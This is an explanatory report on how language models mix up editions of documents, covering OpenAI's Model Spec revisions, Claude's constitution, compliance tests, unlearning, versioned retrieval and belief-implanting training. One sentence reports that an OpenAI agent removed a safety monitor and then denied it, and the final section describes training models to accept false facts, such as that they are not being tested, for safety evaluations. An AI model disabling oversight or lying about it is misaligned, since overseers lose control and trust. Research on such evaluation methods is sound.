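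A warning against old knowledge also has to suit the version a project uses. Vercel notes that models can make the reverse error, suggesting new functions for a project on an older release. Next.js now addresses this by shipping each release with its own documentation. Its instructions in AGENTS.md direct agents to that copy because the installed version may differ from their training data. HeroUI's command downloads the latest documentation, which may not match a project on an earlier release. An agent converting a project from HeroUI version 2 to version 3 also needs the old knowledge that the guide forbids, so HeroUI offers separate migration documentation.

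Listing the old forms could also lead an agent to use them. In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani argues that even a passing mention of an old tool in an instruction file can bias an agent towards it. He gives no measurements, but Guo and colleagues' dialogues, in which a user mentioned an old choice again, suggest a similar effect in a weaker model. Nobody appears to have compared HeroUI's table of old and new forms with a guide that shows only the new ones.

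The warnings also go out of date. The fuller copy of HeroUI's guide, hosted in an online directory of skills, tells agents to use the beta packages of version 3, but HeroUI's own documentation now lists version 3 as stable.

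## Revised behaviour specifications and company policies

Developers also publish behaviour specifications for their own models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies have revised these documents, and old editions remain available. Mixing up two editions could do more harm than quoting an old expense limit, because a specification covers matters such as what an agent may do without asking.

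### Policies in the prompt and policies in the weights

A developer can put a policy in the prompt, or train the model to follow the policy without seeing its text. If the policy is in the prompt, a revision takes effect as soon as someone replaces the text, but every request has to include the whole document, which can be expensive. According to *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policies behind commercial assistants are probably 1,000 to 50,000 tokens long, while a typical question is 50 to 200.

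Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way of training policies into a model, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It teaches a model to recall safety policies while it reasons, and works as follows:

1. The researchers sort prompts by safety category, so that they can pair each prompt with the relevant policy text.
2. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy text together. It writes out reasoning that applies the policy, then a response.
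3. A second model, which also has the policy text, grades the results, and the researchers discard those with low grades.
4. The researchers delete the policy text from the remaining prompts and fine-tune the model on them. The model now gets only the user's prompt but has to produce reasoning that draws on the policy, so training pushes the policy's content into the weights.
5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts without the policy text. A grader that has the text scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

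In the original work, the model learned from its own reasoning. Later studies often take the reasoning from another model, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger model to teach weaker ones. Deleting the text in step 4 is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the policy in every prompt and then removed the policy, the model's answers were close to random.

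Editing the policy document does not change a model trained in this way. The developer has to generate new reasoning under the revised text, grade it against that text, retrain the model and give the reinforcement-learning grader the new edition. Old examples left in the training data would reinforce the old rule. If a company trained its assistant this way on the 2024 expense policy, it would have learned to write "the limit is $50" in its own reasoning, and might still do so after the company updated the document.

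Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, a model should ignore an instruction if a later message of equal authority in the conversation contradicts it (OpenAI, 2025). This rule depends on the order of the messages. Editions of a document stored in the model's weights have no such order, apart from any dates the model has learned to associate with them.

### Editions of Claude's constitution

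Anthropic published Claude's first constitution in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). It was a list of standalone principles, and Claude had trouble applying them to situations they didn't cover.

In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the system prompt (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), and Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training. The episode is good evidence that a model can store much of a specification's wording as well as its general sense, though Askell's confirmation doesn't establish that every sentence Weiss recovered was exact.

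Anthropic published a new constitution on 21 January 2026. It is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It has more than 35,000 tokens and is over ten times as long as the published system prompt of Opus 4.5. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic says the main change is from specifying what it wants to explaining why, with fixed rules only for a few high-stakes matters.

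Anthropic also promised to keep an up-to-date version of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) on its website. In late November 2026, the preface on the site still matched the January text and mentioned no revision. The PDF has "January 2026" beside the page number, which could help a model link the text to its edition if a copy keeps that line.

There are therefore at least three texts, from 2023, 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's announcement doesn't identify which models learned from which text. If a Claude model applied a principle found only in an older text, an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had trained the model on that text or the model had learned the principle from the web.

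### Editions of the Model Spec

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec more often. Its central idea is the chain of command, a ranking that determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the order in the first edition, from 2024, as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, tool. Some rules were outside this ranking until the second edition included them, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The table lists the main dated releases since then, based on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

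| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Puts all rules inside the chain of command and adds a "guideline" level for weak defaults |
| 12 September 2025 | Renames the top level from Platform to Root and ranks it above System; adds principles for agents |
| 27 October 2025 | Adds guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Adds principles for users under 18 |
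| 18 August 2026 | Clarifies how to handle false premises; removes guidance for models that predate reasoning |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganises the document around five values and drops most style rules |

OpenAI keeps a public archive of every release of its behaviour specification since February 2025. Anyone can look up the rule in force on a given day, for instance to judge whether a model's action in November 2025 complied with the specification at the time. The archive also keeps superseded text on the web, where developers may collect it to train later models.

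Many of these changes are additions. A model that misses an added rule may have stale knowledge, but there is no earlier rule on the same point to confuse with the new one. The risk of source confusion is greatest where two editions give different instructions for the same situation. That may not happen often, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October 2026 edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

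### One provision before and after revision

The principle "Control and communicate side effects" entered the Model Spec in September 2025. Under it, an agent should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as possible. It was a root-level rule until the October 2026 release, which made it a user-level principle, according to the changelog.

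The new level changes who can override the principle. The October 2025 edition defines root rules as ones that system messages, developers and users cannot override. User-level rules are defaults that a user or developer can override with an explicit instruction.

| | Before 29 October 2026 | Since 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the principle | Root | User |
| User explicitly asks the agent not to report side effects | The principle still applies | The request prevails, unless a higher rule forbids it |

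Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and adds that it shouldn't report anything else it changes. On a plain reading, the older edition requires the agent to disclose an irreversible deletion, and the newer one lets it stay silent. The difference may be smaller in practice. Mowshowitz regretted the change but mentioned that Claude Opus found no functional difference, given what users could already ask for.

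The new edition also contains a separate root-level rule on side effects. The model must treat them as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Because the older principle on side effects has moved, a model could easily remember correctly that root-level rules cover side effects but recall the wrong rule.

The editions also differ in vocabulary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 text calls the model "GPT". Earlier editions call it "the assistant". This gives a model an easy clue to which edition a quoted passage comes from, but it doesn't help when a user asks the model to tidy a folder and quotes neither edition.

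### What a compliance score measures

In March 2026, OpenAI released a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. Each comes with a note explaining what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking uses the Model Spec and this note to grade each response five times from 1 to 7. A response counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7.

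| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe caution that some improvement is to be expected, because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models, but they also see real progress. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the effect of judging older models by newer policies "small", but gives no figure.

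An overall score can't supply that figure. Let r be the share of prompts that test provisions changed since a model's training, u its compliance on the unchanged provisions and c its compliance on the changed ones. Then

score = (1 − r)·u + r·c

Suppose a revision changes 20% of a specification's provisions. One model perfectly follows the old edition, so it gets every unchanged provision right and every changed one wrong. Another knows the current edition but obeys any given provision only 80% of the time. Both score 80% when tested against the current edition, but the first needs training on the new text, while the second already knows that text and needs better training to follow it.

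The formula shows how extensive the revisions must be to explain a given gap. GPT-4o scored 72%, 17 points below GPT-5 Thinking. If revisions accounted for the whole gap, GPT-4o would comply 89% of the time on unchanged provisions, and r would have to be at least 1 − 72/89, or 19%. That minimum, about 114 of the 596 prompts, assumes that GPT-4o never complied with a changed provision. If it complied with half of them, r would have to be about 44%. OpenAI could show how much of the gap is due to revisions by publishing separate scores for changed and unchanged provisions.

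Other comparisons suggest that the edition explains only part of the difference in scores. GPT-5 Instant scored 7 points below GPT-5 Thinking, although both date from around the same time. GPT-5.4 Thinking is newer than GPT-5 Thinking but scored 2 points lower, a gap that could be chance on 596 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have raised its own score.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, miss unusual situations or generalise in unintended ways. Of these reasons, only the lag directly involves versions. According to Constantin, a week before the October 2026 edition was released, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied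 it. Both that edition and the previous one told models not to lie, so confusing the two wouldn't explain the denial.

The test predates the last two releases in the table above. It also uses simple text conversations and leaves out agents with tools, where the rule on side effects matters most.

### Giving a trained model a changed policy

A company that trains its assistant on one policy will eventually need it to follow another. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images. Some of their policies were decision trees about pictures of simple objects, with conditions nested up to six levels deep. Others set rules for choosing among 13 tools, including which version of a tool to call.

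The researchers trained the model on examples of reasoning under the policy, then used reinforcement learning. Their full method added an initial stage in which the model practised predicting the policy's text. During reinforcement learning, the full method also trained the model on answers it had written with the policy in view.

In the "policy override" test, the researchers put a changed policy in the trained model's prompt. The decision trees kept their names but had new conditions, and the new tool rules called for a different version of a tool. The table compares the model's scores on this test with its scores on the original policy, with and without that policy's text in the prompt.

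| Policy and training | Original, no text | Original, text in prompt | Changed, text in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only tree, simpler method | 47.1% | 19.0% | 30.8% |
| Text-only tree, full method | 65.9% | 35.2% | 48.7% |
| Tree with images, simpler method | 64.5% | 20.9% | 34.0% |
| Tree with images, full method | 84.7% | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Tool rules, simpler method | 72.2% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
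| Tool rules, full method | 81.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |

For the decision trees, a long policy in the prompt may have disrupted the model whatever the policy required, although the drop from the first column to the last looks like interference from the old policy. The model had learned to work without the text, and putting the original policy back in the prompt (middle column) lowered accuracy even more than giving the model a changed one.

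The tool rules are the only case in which the model did worse with the changed policy in the prompt than with the original. The gap was 11 points with the simpler method and 4 with the full one. The model already scored 2 points lower on the changed tool rules before training, so part of the gap may arise because those rules are harder. The rest is modest evidence that the old rules competed with the new ones.

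On the text-only trees, a model trained on answers alone, without reasoning, followed a changed policy 5.4% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model with no policy training. Learning the old answers had apparently made the model less able to read a new policy. The methods that used reinforcement learning avoided this problem.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not how many of the wrong answers were right under the old policy. That number would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from source confusion.

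### Old specifications in later training data

A model may have learned the text of an old specification even if its post-training never included it. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution and the discussion of it will spread through future training data, and that Anthropic has no clean way to filter them out. If Anthropic changes the document, later versions of Claude and other companies' models will learn of the change.

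This argument is plausible, since web data often contains old copies of Wikipedia pages years after their revision, and people quote a much-discussed constitution as well as copy it. But the argument concerns what models will know, and a model can know about an old edition without following it. Commentary may even help models attribute rules to the right edition, because a review like Mowshowitz's comparison of two Model Specs puts the old and new rules side by side and labels them, which plain copies seldom do.

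The main reply is that a developer's own training can outweigh what a model absorbs from the web. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude helps write training material based on it, including documents that teach it, conversations where it might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can produce as much of this material as it likes from the current edition, but it doesn't control how often websites quote an old one.

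Anthropic also expects explanations to work better than bare rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. This supports the view that documents can shape behaviour beyond the situations they describe. The experiments didn't compare editions, so they don't show that documents about a new edition displace an old one.

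The reply is probably right about provisions on which the developer trains the model heavily. It is weaker for provisions that rarely come up in training, because a few old quotations might be most of what the model has seen of them. In experiments with contradictory biographies, a fact could stay in the weights after another had become the usual answer, and the wording of a prompt could bring it back. A user who writes in the vocabulary of an old edition might accidentally get an answer based on that edition.

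### A test with paired provisions

Neither OpenAI's compliance scores nor the policy-override test measures whether a model mixes up versions of its own specification. The risk is inferred from experiments on other material, such as the benchmark of Chinese law in which models recognised old statutes but didn't apply them. A direct test is possible because OpenAI's archive preserves the text from before and after each revision.

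Researchers would begin with pairs of provisions that require different actions in the same situation. For the rule on side effects, the situation could be a user telling an agent not to report them. Another could be a conflict between a system message and a top-level rule, because the platform and system levels had equal authority before September 2025. People who know both editions should first agree on what action each requires, because it is unclear whether the change to the side-effects rule makes any practical difference.

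The researchers would then test the model without the text in the prompt. They would ask it to state the current provision, match each provision to its edition and act in a realistic case. For the matching question, they would have to paraphrase the provisions, since the words "GPT" and "the assistant" would otherwise reveal the edition. Graders would check each action against both editions.

| States the current rule | Matches rules to editions | Action in the case | Likely fault |
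|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fits the old edition | Stale knowledge |
| Yes | No | Fits the old edition | Source confusion in attribution |
| Yes | Yes | Fits the old edition | Source confusion in selection |
| Yes | Yes | Fits neither edition | Poor compliance |

A model's behaviour might also match the old edition for an unrelated reason. An agent that reports a deletion after a user has told it not to may be following the old root-level rule, or it may be cautious. To tell these apart, the test should include defaults that users have always been able to override. An agent that lets users override those defaults but still reports side effects against their wishes is more likely to be applying the old rule.

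A fair selection test should include some cases that call for the old edition, such as a request to judge a November 2025 transcript by the rules then in force. Repeating the ordinary cases with the current edition in the prompt would show whether supplying the text is enough to correct the errors.

A developer could go further and train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes the old edition and the commentary on it. Both copies would then receive the same training on the new edition. If the copy trained on the old edition followed old provisions more often than the other, the old text must still be influencing it, and the size of the difference would measure that influence.

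## Tests of remedies

A test with paired provisions would show a developer whether a model never learned the current version, mixes up the two versions, or knows both and applies the wrong one. Each fault needs a different repair. Researchers have tried changing the text a model learns from, the weights of a trained model, the search that fetches its documents, and the way it reads those documents. Most of these experiments had other purposes, such as citing sources or keeping code up to date, so many of the results are only indirect evidence about source confusion.

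### Attaching a source to every document

Source-aware training links each piece of content to the document it came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document a short identifier and taught a model to cite those identifiers.

They generated 100,000 documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, such as where someone studied or worked. The identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames, so a document about Austin, Brown, Goodwin and Johnston became "bro-goo-aus-joh". Training had two stages:

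1. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, continued its pretraining on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions, each followed by the answer and the identifier of the document that supported it. These questions covered only half of the documents.

The main test used questions about the other half of the documents. The second stage never paired these documents' facts with their identifiers, so the model could cite them correctly only if it had learned the pairing in the first stage.

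The model cited the left-out documents poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those. Replacing the surname letters with eight random digits lowered that citation rate to 39.8%, so the letters helped but didn't account for most of the success. The researchers allowed the model to produce only existing identifiers, which ruled out fabricated sources.

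Khalifa and colleagues suggest that putting an identifier at the end of a document teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after each sentence ties it to individual facts, but this added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A method that added less text put the identifier once at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked on held-out documents, but it made answers longer.

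The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Documents that shared a training sequence had to be separated, because otherwise the model attached one document's identifier to another's facts.

Each fact appeared in only one document, so the experiment did not test multiple versions of the same document. A sentence that stayed the same in two editions of a policy would have two correct identifiers. A closer test would add a second edition of every document with one fact changed.

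The benefit is also limited because the model gives its answer before the identifier. An assistant could answer $50 for the March 2026 dinner and accurately cite the 2024 edition, so it would attribute the answer correctly but have selected the wrong edition. The citation would at least let the employee notice the error. Training would probably have to make the model name the edition first to influence the answer itself.

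### Dates at the head of the text

Dates, unlike arbitrary identifiers, show which version came first. Dhingra and colleagues (2022) trained models on text with a date marker in front. *Temporal Attention for Language Models* (Rosin and Radinsky, 2022) reports that this improved the models' memory for facts that hold only for a certain period.

Rosin and Radinsky built the date into the model's attention instead. Normally, the attention score between two tokens depends on a query vector q for one and a key vector k for the other. Their version is

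score = q · (TᵀT / ‖T‖) · kᵀ / √d

where T contains learned vectors for the date of the text, ‖T‖ is its size and d is the length of the key vector. The same two words can therefore influence each other differently in a text from 1850 and one from 1990. The extra computation was negligible for BERT, the early language model they used.

One study tested whether its model could rank words by how much their meanings had changed between two periods. The model beat earlier methods in English, German and Latin, on lists of 37 to 48 words. This shows that a date can shape how a model represents a word. It provides little evidence that a date affects how a model handles facts, and none that it helps a model choose between two nearly identical rules.

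In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model answered questions much worse when the identifier was at the start of each document than in the other positions. They suspect that the model learned to recall facts after seeing an identifier, which the questions didn't contain. A date header could have the same effect.

In the earlier calculation, the model learned to blend the two limits from the unlabelled policy pages. If every page had a date, the model would have no unlabelled pages to learn that blend from, but an employee's question would still have no date, and the training loss would not determine the answer. Leaving some pages undated would prepare the model for such questions but bring back the blend. The practical solution is to put a date in the question too. For a dinner in November 2025, that has to be the date of the meal, not the current date that a system prompt usually supplies.

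### Editing old function calls

New labels in the training data help only models that have not been trained yet. For a finished model, a developer can change the weights directly. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* compares ten ways to edit three small code models so that they write a library's new function call instead of the deprecated one, such as `torch.linalg.svd` instead of `torch.svd` in PyTorch. The tests covered 82 pairs of calls and used only prompts where the model had written the old call in all three attempts.

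AdaLoRA, which adjusts the attention modules in every layer through small added matrices, produced the new call most reliably, on 98% to 99% of the edited prompts. But on unrelated prompts, the edited models kept their original function call only about half the time.

The paper therefore proposes AdaLoRA-L, which edits fewer layers. It scores each layer by the average squared gradient of its weights, which measures how strongly small changes to those weights would affect the model's chance of writing the new call. Layers that score highly for every function probably hold general knowledge, so the method leaves them unchanged and edits the layers that matter mainly for the target function.

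After editing with AdaLoRA-L, the models generated the new call on at least 98% of edited prompts, and on 74% to 84% of prompts from different code that needed the same function. They kept their original call on 80% to 88% of unrelated prompts. Scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming, changed by less than one point. Each edit took 3.8 seconds on average.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* tested the same method and found severe damage. The HumanEval score fell from 51.8% to 4.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 57.3% to zero for DeepSeek-Coder, two models also edited in the first paper. The three models in the second study lost an average of 90% of their original scores.

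The number of edits probably explains much of the conflict. The first paper reports losses per edit, while the second used more than 2,000 examples for each model and attributes the damage to large-scale editing. The set-ups also differed in other ways. For example, no unedited model in the first paper scored above 47% on HumanEval. The second result is more relevant to a developer who wants to update a whole library, because that job involves many edits to one model.

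### Unlearning them instead

Editing raises the probability of one chosen replacement, while unlearning lowers the probability of the old call without specifying a replacement. Unlearning suits code because code often has several reasonable continuations. In one example, a model made five attempts at code to check whether an object had reached its goal. One attempt used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its official replacement, and three used other functions.

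*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* compares eight unlearning methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Gradient difference performed best overall. It trains the model by raising the loss on completions that contain the old call and lowering it on acceptable completions the model had written for the same prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, with AdaLoRA-L for comparison.

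| Method | Old call | New call | Other calls kept | Unrelated prompts unchanged | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | – | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 13.1% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| Random labels | 0.03% | 0.07% | 16.3% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 5.1% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

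"Other calls kept" is the share of the model's original alternatives that still appeared in five new attempts. Some of the loss is due to chance, because two sets of five random attempts would differ even without training. Negative preference optimisation lowers the model's preference for the old call relative to the original model. The random-label method trains the model to give unrelated completions, and it removed the old call largely by destroying the model's ability to program.

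Gradient difference worked about as well on code not used in training, where Qwen2.5-Coder used the old call in 5.1% of its attempts. It did more harm to the other two models, which kept their original call on 85% and 76% of unrelated prompts. Training took an average of 8.3 hours on one graphics processor.

Unlearning worked less well for functions that a library had deprecated after the model's training cutoff. StarCoder2 still produced the old call in 16.0% of attempts for those functions, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier. It produced the new call in 2.3% of attempts, compared with 15.4%. The StarCoder2 test included only three functions deprecated after the cutoff, but unlearning was also less effective at removing the old calls from DeepSeek-Coder, which was tested on seven. A plausible reason is that the training text presented these calls as correct and contained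 few examples of their replacements, which unlearning can't supply.

### Users who still need the old version

Removing an old version harms anyone it still applies to, such as a developer whose project is pinned to a release that lacks the new function.

The measures in the two papers don't cover users on old releases. Every deprecated call counts against the model, even `torch.svd` in a project on an old release where it was the right choice. The tests for unwanted damage cover only unrelated calls and general programming. A model can therefore score well by defaulting to new versions, even if it can't choose the right version for a project.

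The harm may be small for a function that works in every release still in use, or for one that is too unsafe to call. It is also unclear how much of the old knowledge disappears. Gradient difference left the models' internal representations almost unchanged, which may mean the knowledge was suppressed rather than deleted. If so, an old call might still be recoverable, but a user with an old project could not count on getting it.

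The objection is much stronger for law and company policy. Models already apply China's Civil Code too often, so suppressing the earlier statutes would make this error more common.

Some methods update the code a model writes without overwriting its original weights. The unlearning experiments used LoRA, which stores the changes in small, separate matrices that a developer could load only for projects on recent releases. Another method, REPLACEAPI, changes only the model's output. It searches for a deprecated call, substitutes the new one, and has the model finish the code again.

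REPLACEAPI produced the new call in about 97% of the prompts from different code, compared with 74% to 84% for AdaLoRA-L. It took about twice as long per completion, and on the edited prompts it got the whole line right only 13% to 23% of the time, compared with 64% to 92% for AdaLoRA-L. Changing a function's name doesn't teach the model the new function's parameters. But a developer can switch REPLACEAPI off for an old project, and the project's requirements file often contains the information needed to decide whether to do so.

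### Searching within one version

Storing the versions outside the model's weights avoids the need to erase any of them, as long as a search returns the right one. Ordinary retrieval splits documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Near-duplicate versions have very similar embeddings, and including a version number in the question has little effect on which passages the search returns.

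*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives an example from PyTorch, which added a parameter called `bias` to one component in version 2.1. For a question about `bias` in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the pages for later releases mentioned the parameter and so matched the question better.

VersionRAG builds an index that lists each document's versions in order and links each passage to its version. It also stores the changes between consecutive versions. Some of these changes come from published change logs. For the rest, a program compares the two texts and a language model describes the differences.

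One of the paper's example questions concerns the stability of `assert.CallTracker` in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. VersionRAG handles it as follows:

1. A language model classifies the question as a request for content from a particular version. It extracts the document name, "assert", and the version, 15.14.0.
2. The system finds the entry for that version in the index.
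3. It runs a similarity search restricted to passages from that version, so similar pages from other releases can't appear in the results.
4. A language model writes the answer from the passages found.

A passage from version 3.13 of a manual can prove that a feature exists in 3.13, but not that 3.12 lacked it. Finding out when a feature changed requires comparing two versions, and often no passage states the difference. If the user asks when Node.js removed `assert.CallTracker`, the system therefore looks up the stored changes instead of a passage.

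Stuhlmann and colleagues tested the system on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended UK Acts of Parliament. In the table, "flat retrieval" means the ordinary method.

| Model | Software: flat | Software: VersionRAG | Law: flat | Law: VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.8% | 89.4% | 24.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40.5% | 94.4% | 24.5% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 34.3% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 74.4% |
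| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 84.2% | 26.0% | 72.0% |

The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of six types of question. Flat retrieval cannot reliably list all the versions of a document or find a change that no passage mentions, so the size of the gap depends partly on how many questions require these tasks. Real users might ask such questions less often. Language models wrote the questions and answers, and no lawyer reviewed the legal ones. Two people checked 120 answers and found that 1.7% were wrong, far too few to explain gaps of this size.

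Most of the improvement came from simple labels. With GPT-5.4 mini, a filter on document and version reached 85.5% on the software questions without any graph of relationships. The indexed lineage without stored changes scored 86.1%, which is not a meaningful difference. Adding the stored changes raised accuracy from 59% to 86% on questions about changes that no document stated.

A company with a small archive could therefore get much of the benefit by recording the edition of every passage and filtering by edition. VersionRAG used about 5,000 to 6,000 language-model tokens to index each additional version. GraphRAG, a more general system that extracts relationships from every passage, used at least 135,000.

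Incomplete archives make the answers less precise. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, the system identified the exact version in which a change occurred in 19.6% of cases, down from 82.2%. But in 85.0% of cases it correctly placed the change between two of the remaining versions. Branching histories are a harder problem, because VersionRAG treats each document's versions as a single sequence, while software maintainers often support several release lines at once. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, so even a release date doesn't identify one version.

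### Filtering by date when the date is in dispute

Most legal and policy questions describe events instead of naming a version. A search system could use the date of the event to find the version then in force, which is the one with the latest effective date on or before the event.

Suppose the two expense policies took effect on 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2026. An employee pays for a dinner on 14 November 2025 and claims the money on 10 February 2026. The rule selects the 2024 edition, with its $50 limit, for the date of the dinner, and the 2026 edition, with its $75 limit, for the date of the claim. Both selections are correct, but the rule can't determine which date applies, because that depends on the policy's own terms.

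The law has many such cases, as China's move to the Civil Code showed. The parties to a dispute may also disagree about when something happened, which has to be settled by evidence and not by searching the statutes. Stuhlmann and colleagues leave in-force dates to future work, and VersionRAG does not yet convert calendar dates into software versions.

A wrong date does more harm with a strict filter than with an ordinary search, because the filter excludes the governing version completely, while the search may still return it along with others. If the relevant date is uncertain, the system could search once for each plausible date and label the results. The assistant could then explain that the limit is $50 if the policy goes by the date of the meal and $75 if it goes by the date of the claim.

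That approach puts competing versions back into the prompt, where even a passage labelled with its date can mislead a model. The results should therefore include the clauses that govern the change from one version to the next, because these often determine which date matters.

### Reducing the influence of old entries

If a prompt contains several versions of a text, a model could learn to give less attention to those that later text has replaced. *Learning to Forget* proposes SleepGate, named after the idea that sleep helps the brain clear out old memories. It works on the cache, where a model stores information about earlier tokens to use when processing later ones.

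SleepGate first marks an entry as replaced when a later one appears to concern the same thing. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. The system adds 5 ln r to the entry's attention score, which multiplies its weight by r⁵ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. At r = 0.5, an entry's weight before scaling is 1/32 of what it would be at r = 1.

In the earlier model of competition, the current value had a 20% chance of being copied when there were 16 old values. If the gate gives every old value r = 0.5, that chance would rise to 4/(4 + 16/32), or 89%.

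The experiment used a model with only 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch on streams of artificial tokens. Each stream assigned a series of values to a single key, and the model had to report the last one.

| Values in the stream | SleepGate: correct | SleepGate: old value | Standard cache: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
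| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

The comparison with the standard cache is weak. The standard model was right only 8% of the time even with one value, when there was nothing to interfere. It had barely learned the task, so its low scores with more values aren't evidence that interference caused the failures or that SleepGate removed it. The other four methods never scored above 18%.

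SleepGate gave few old values in streams containing up to ten of them, but failed quickly as more accumulated. The paper's mathematical analysis predicts steady accuracy for any number of updates if the gate reliably recognises old entries, which it evidently did not do in the longer streams. GPT-5 had coped with far more old values without such a mechanism, so it is unclear whether SleepGate would improve a strong current model.

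The training objective also treats the latest value as always correct. SleepGate reduces the weight of old entries without deleting them, so a model might still recover the $50 limit for the November dinner. But the experiment never tested whether a model could retrieve an earlier value, and a gate that works well would make that harder.

### Training models to accept supplied facts

When a model's memory conflicts with a document in the prompt, a developer may want the model to follow the document. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models to do this for use in safety tests. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false during a test, such as that nobody is testing it. The usual method is to fine-tune a separate model for each false belief, using thousands of invented documents. Sutradhar and Roger wanted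 one model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each, several hundred documents written as if it were true. Every training example put the fact in the tag, followed by one of its documents. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to continue as though the tagged fact were true. They also included true facts, empty tags and irrelevant facts, partly to teach the model to leave out facts unrelated to the question.

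The "belief rate" is the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The measure behind the starting figure of 9% counted an answer as a failure if it said that the supplied fact came from the prompt. The original model almost always said this when it went along with a fact, so the low figure doesn't mean that it usually rejected them. This behaviour would be ideal in an expense assistant, because an employee wants an answer that follows the supplied policy and names it. A higher belief rate can therefore mean less attribution, and a developer who used this method would need to reward the model for citing the text.

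The trained model also backed down more often than a separately fine-tuned one when a user challenged it and cited opposing authorities. It was weaker on facts dated after its training cutoff, largely because it still attributed them to the prompt. A further round of training penalised these attributions and raised the belief rate on several tests. But the higher scores are harder to interpret because that round trained the model directly on the measure of belief.

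Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside the model by converting its activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were about as rare when the fact in the tag was false as when it was true. The model's general abilities did not noticeably decline. These results are reasonable evidence that training can make a small model rely on supplied text that contradicts its memory, although the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts.

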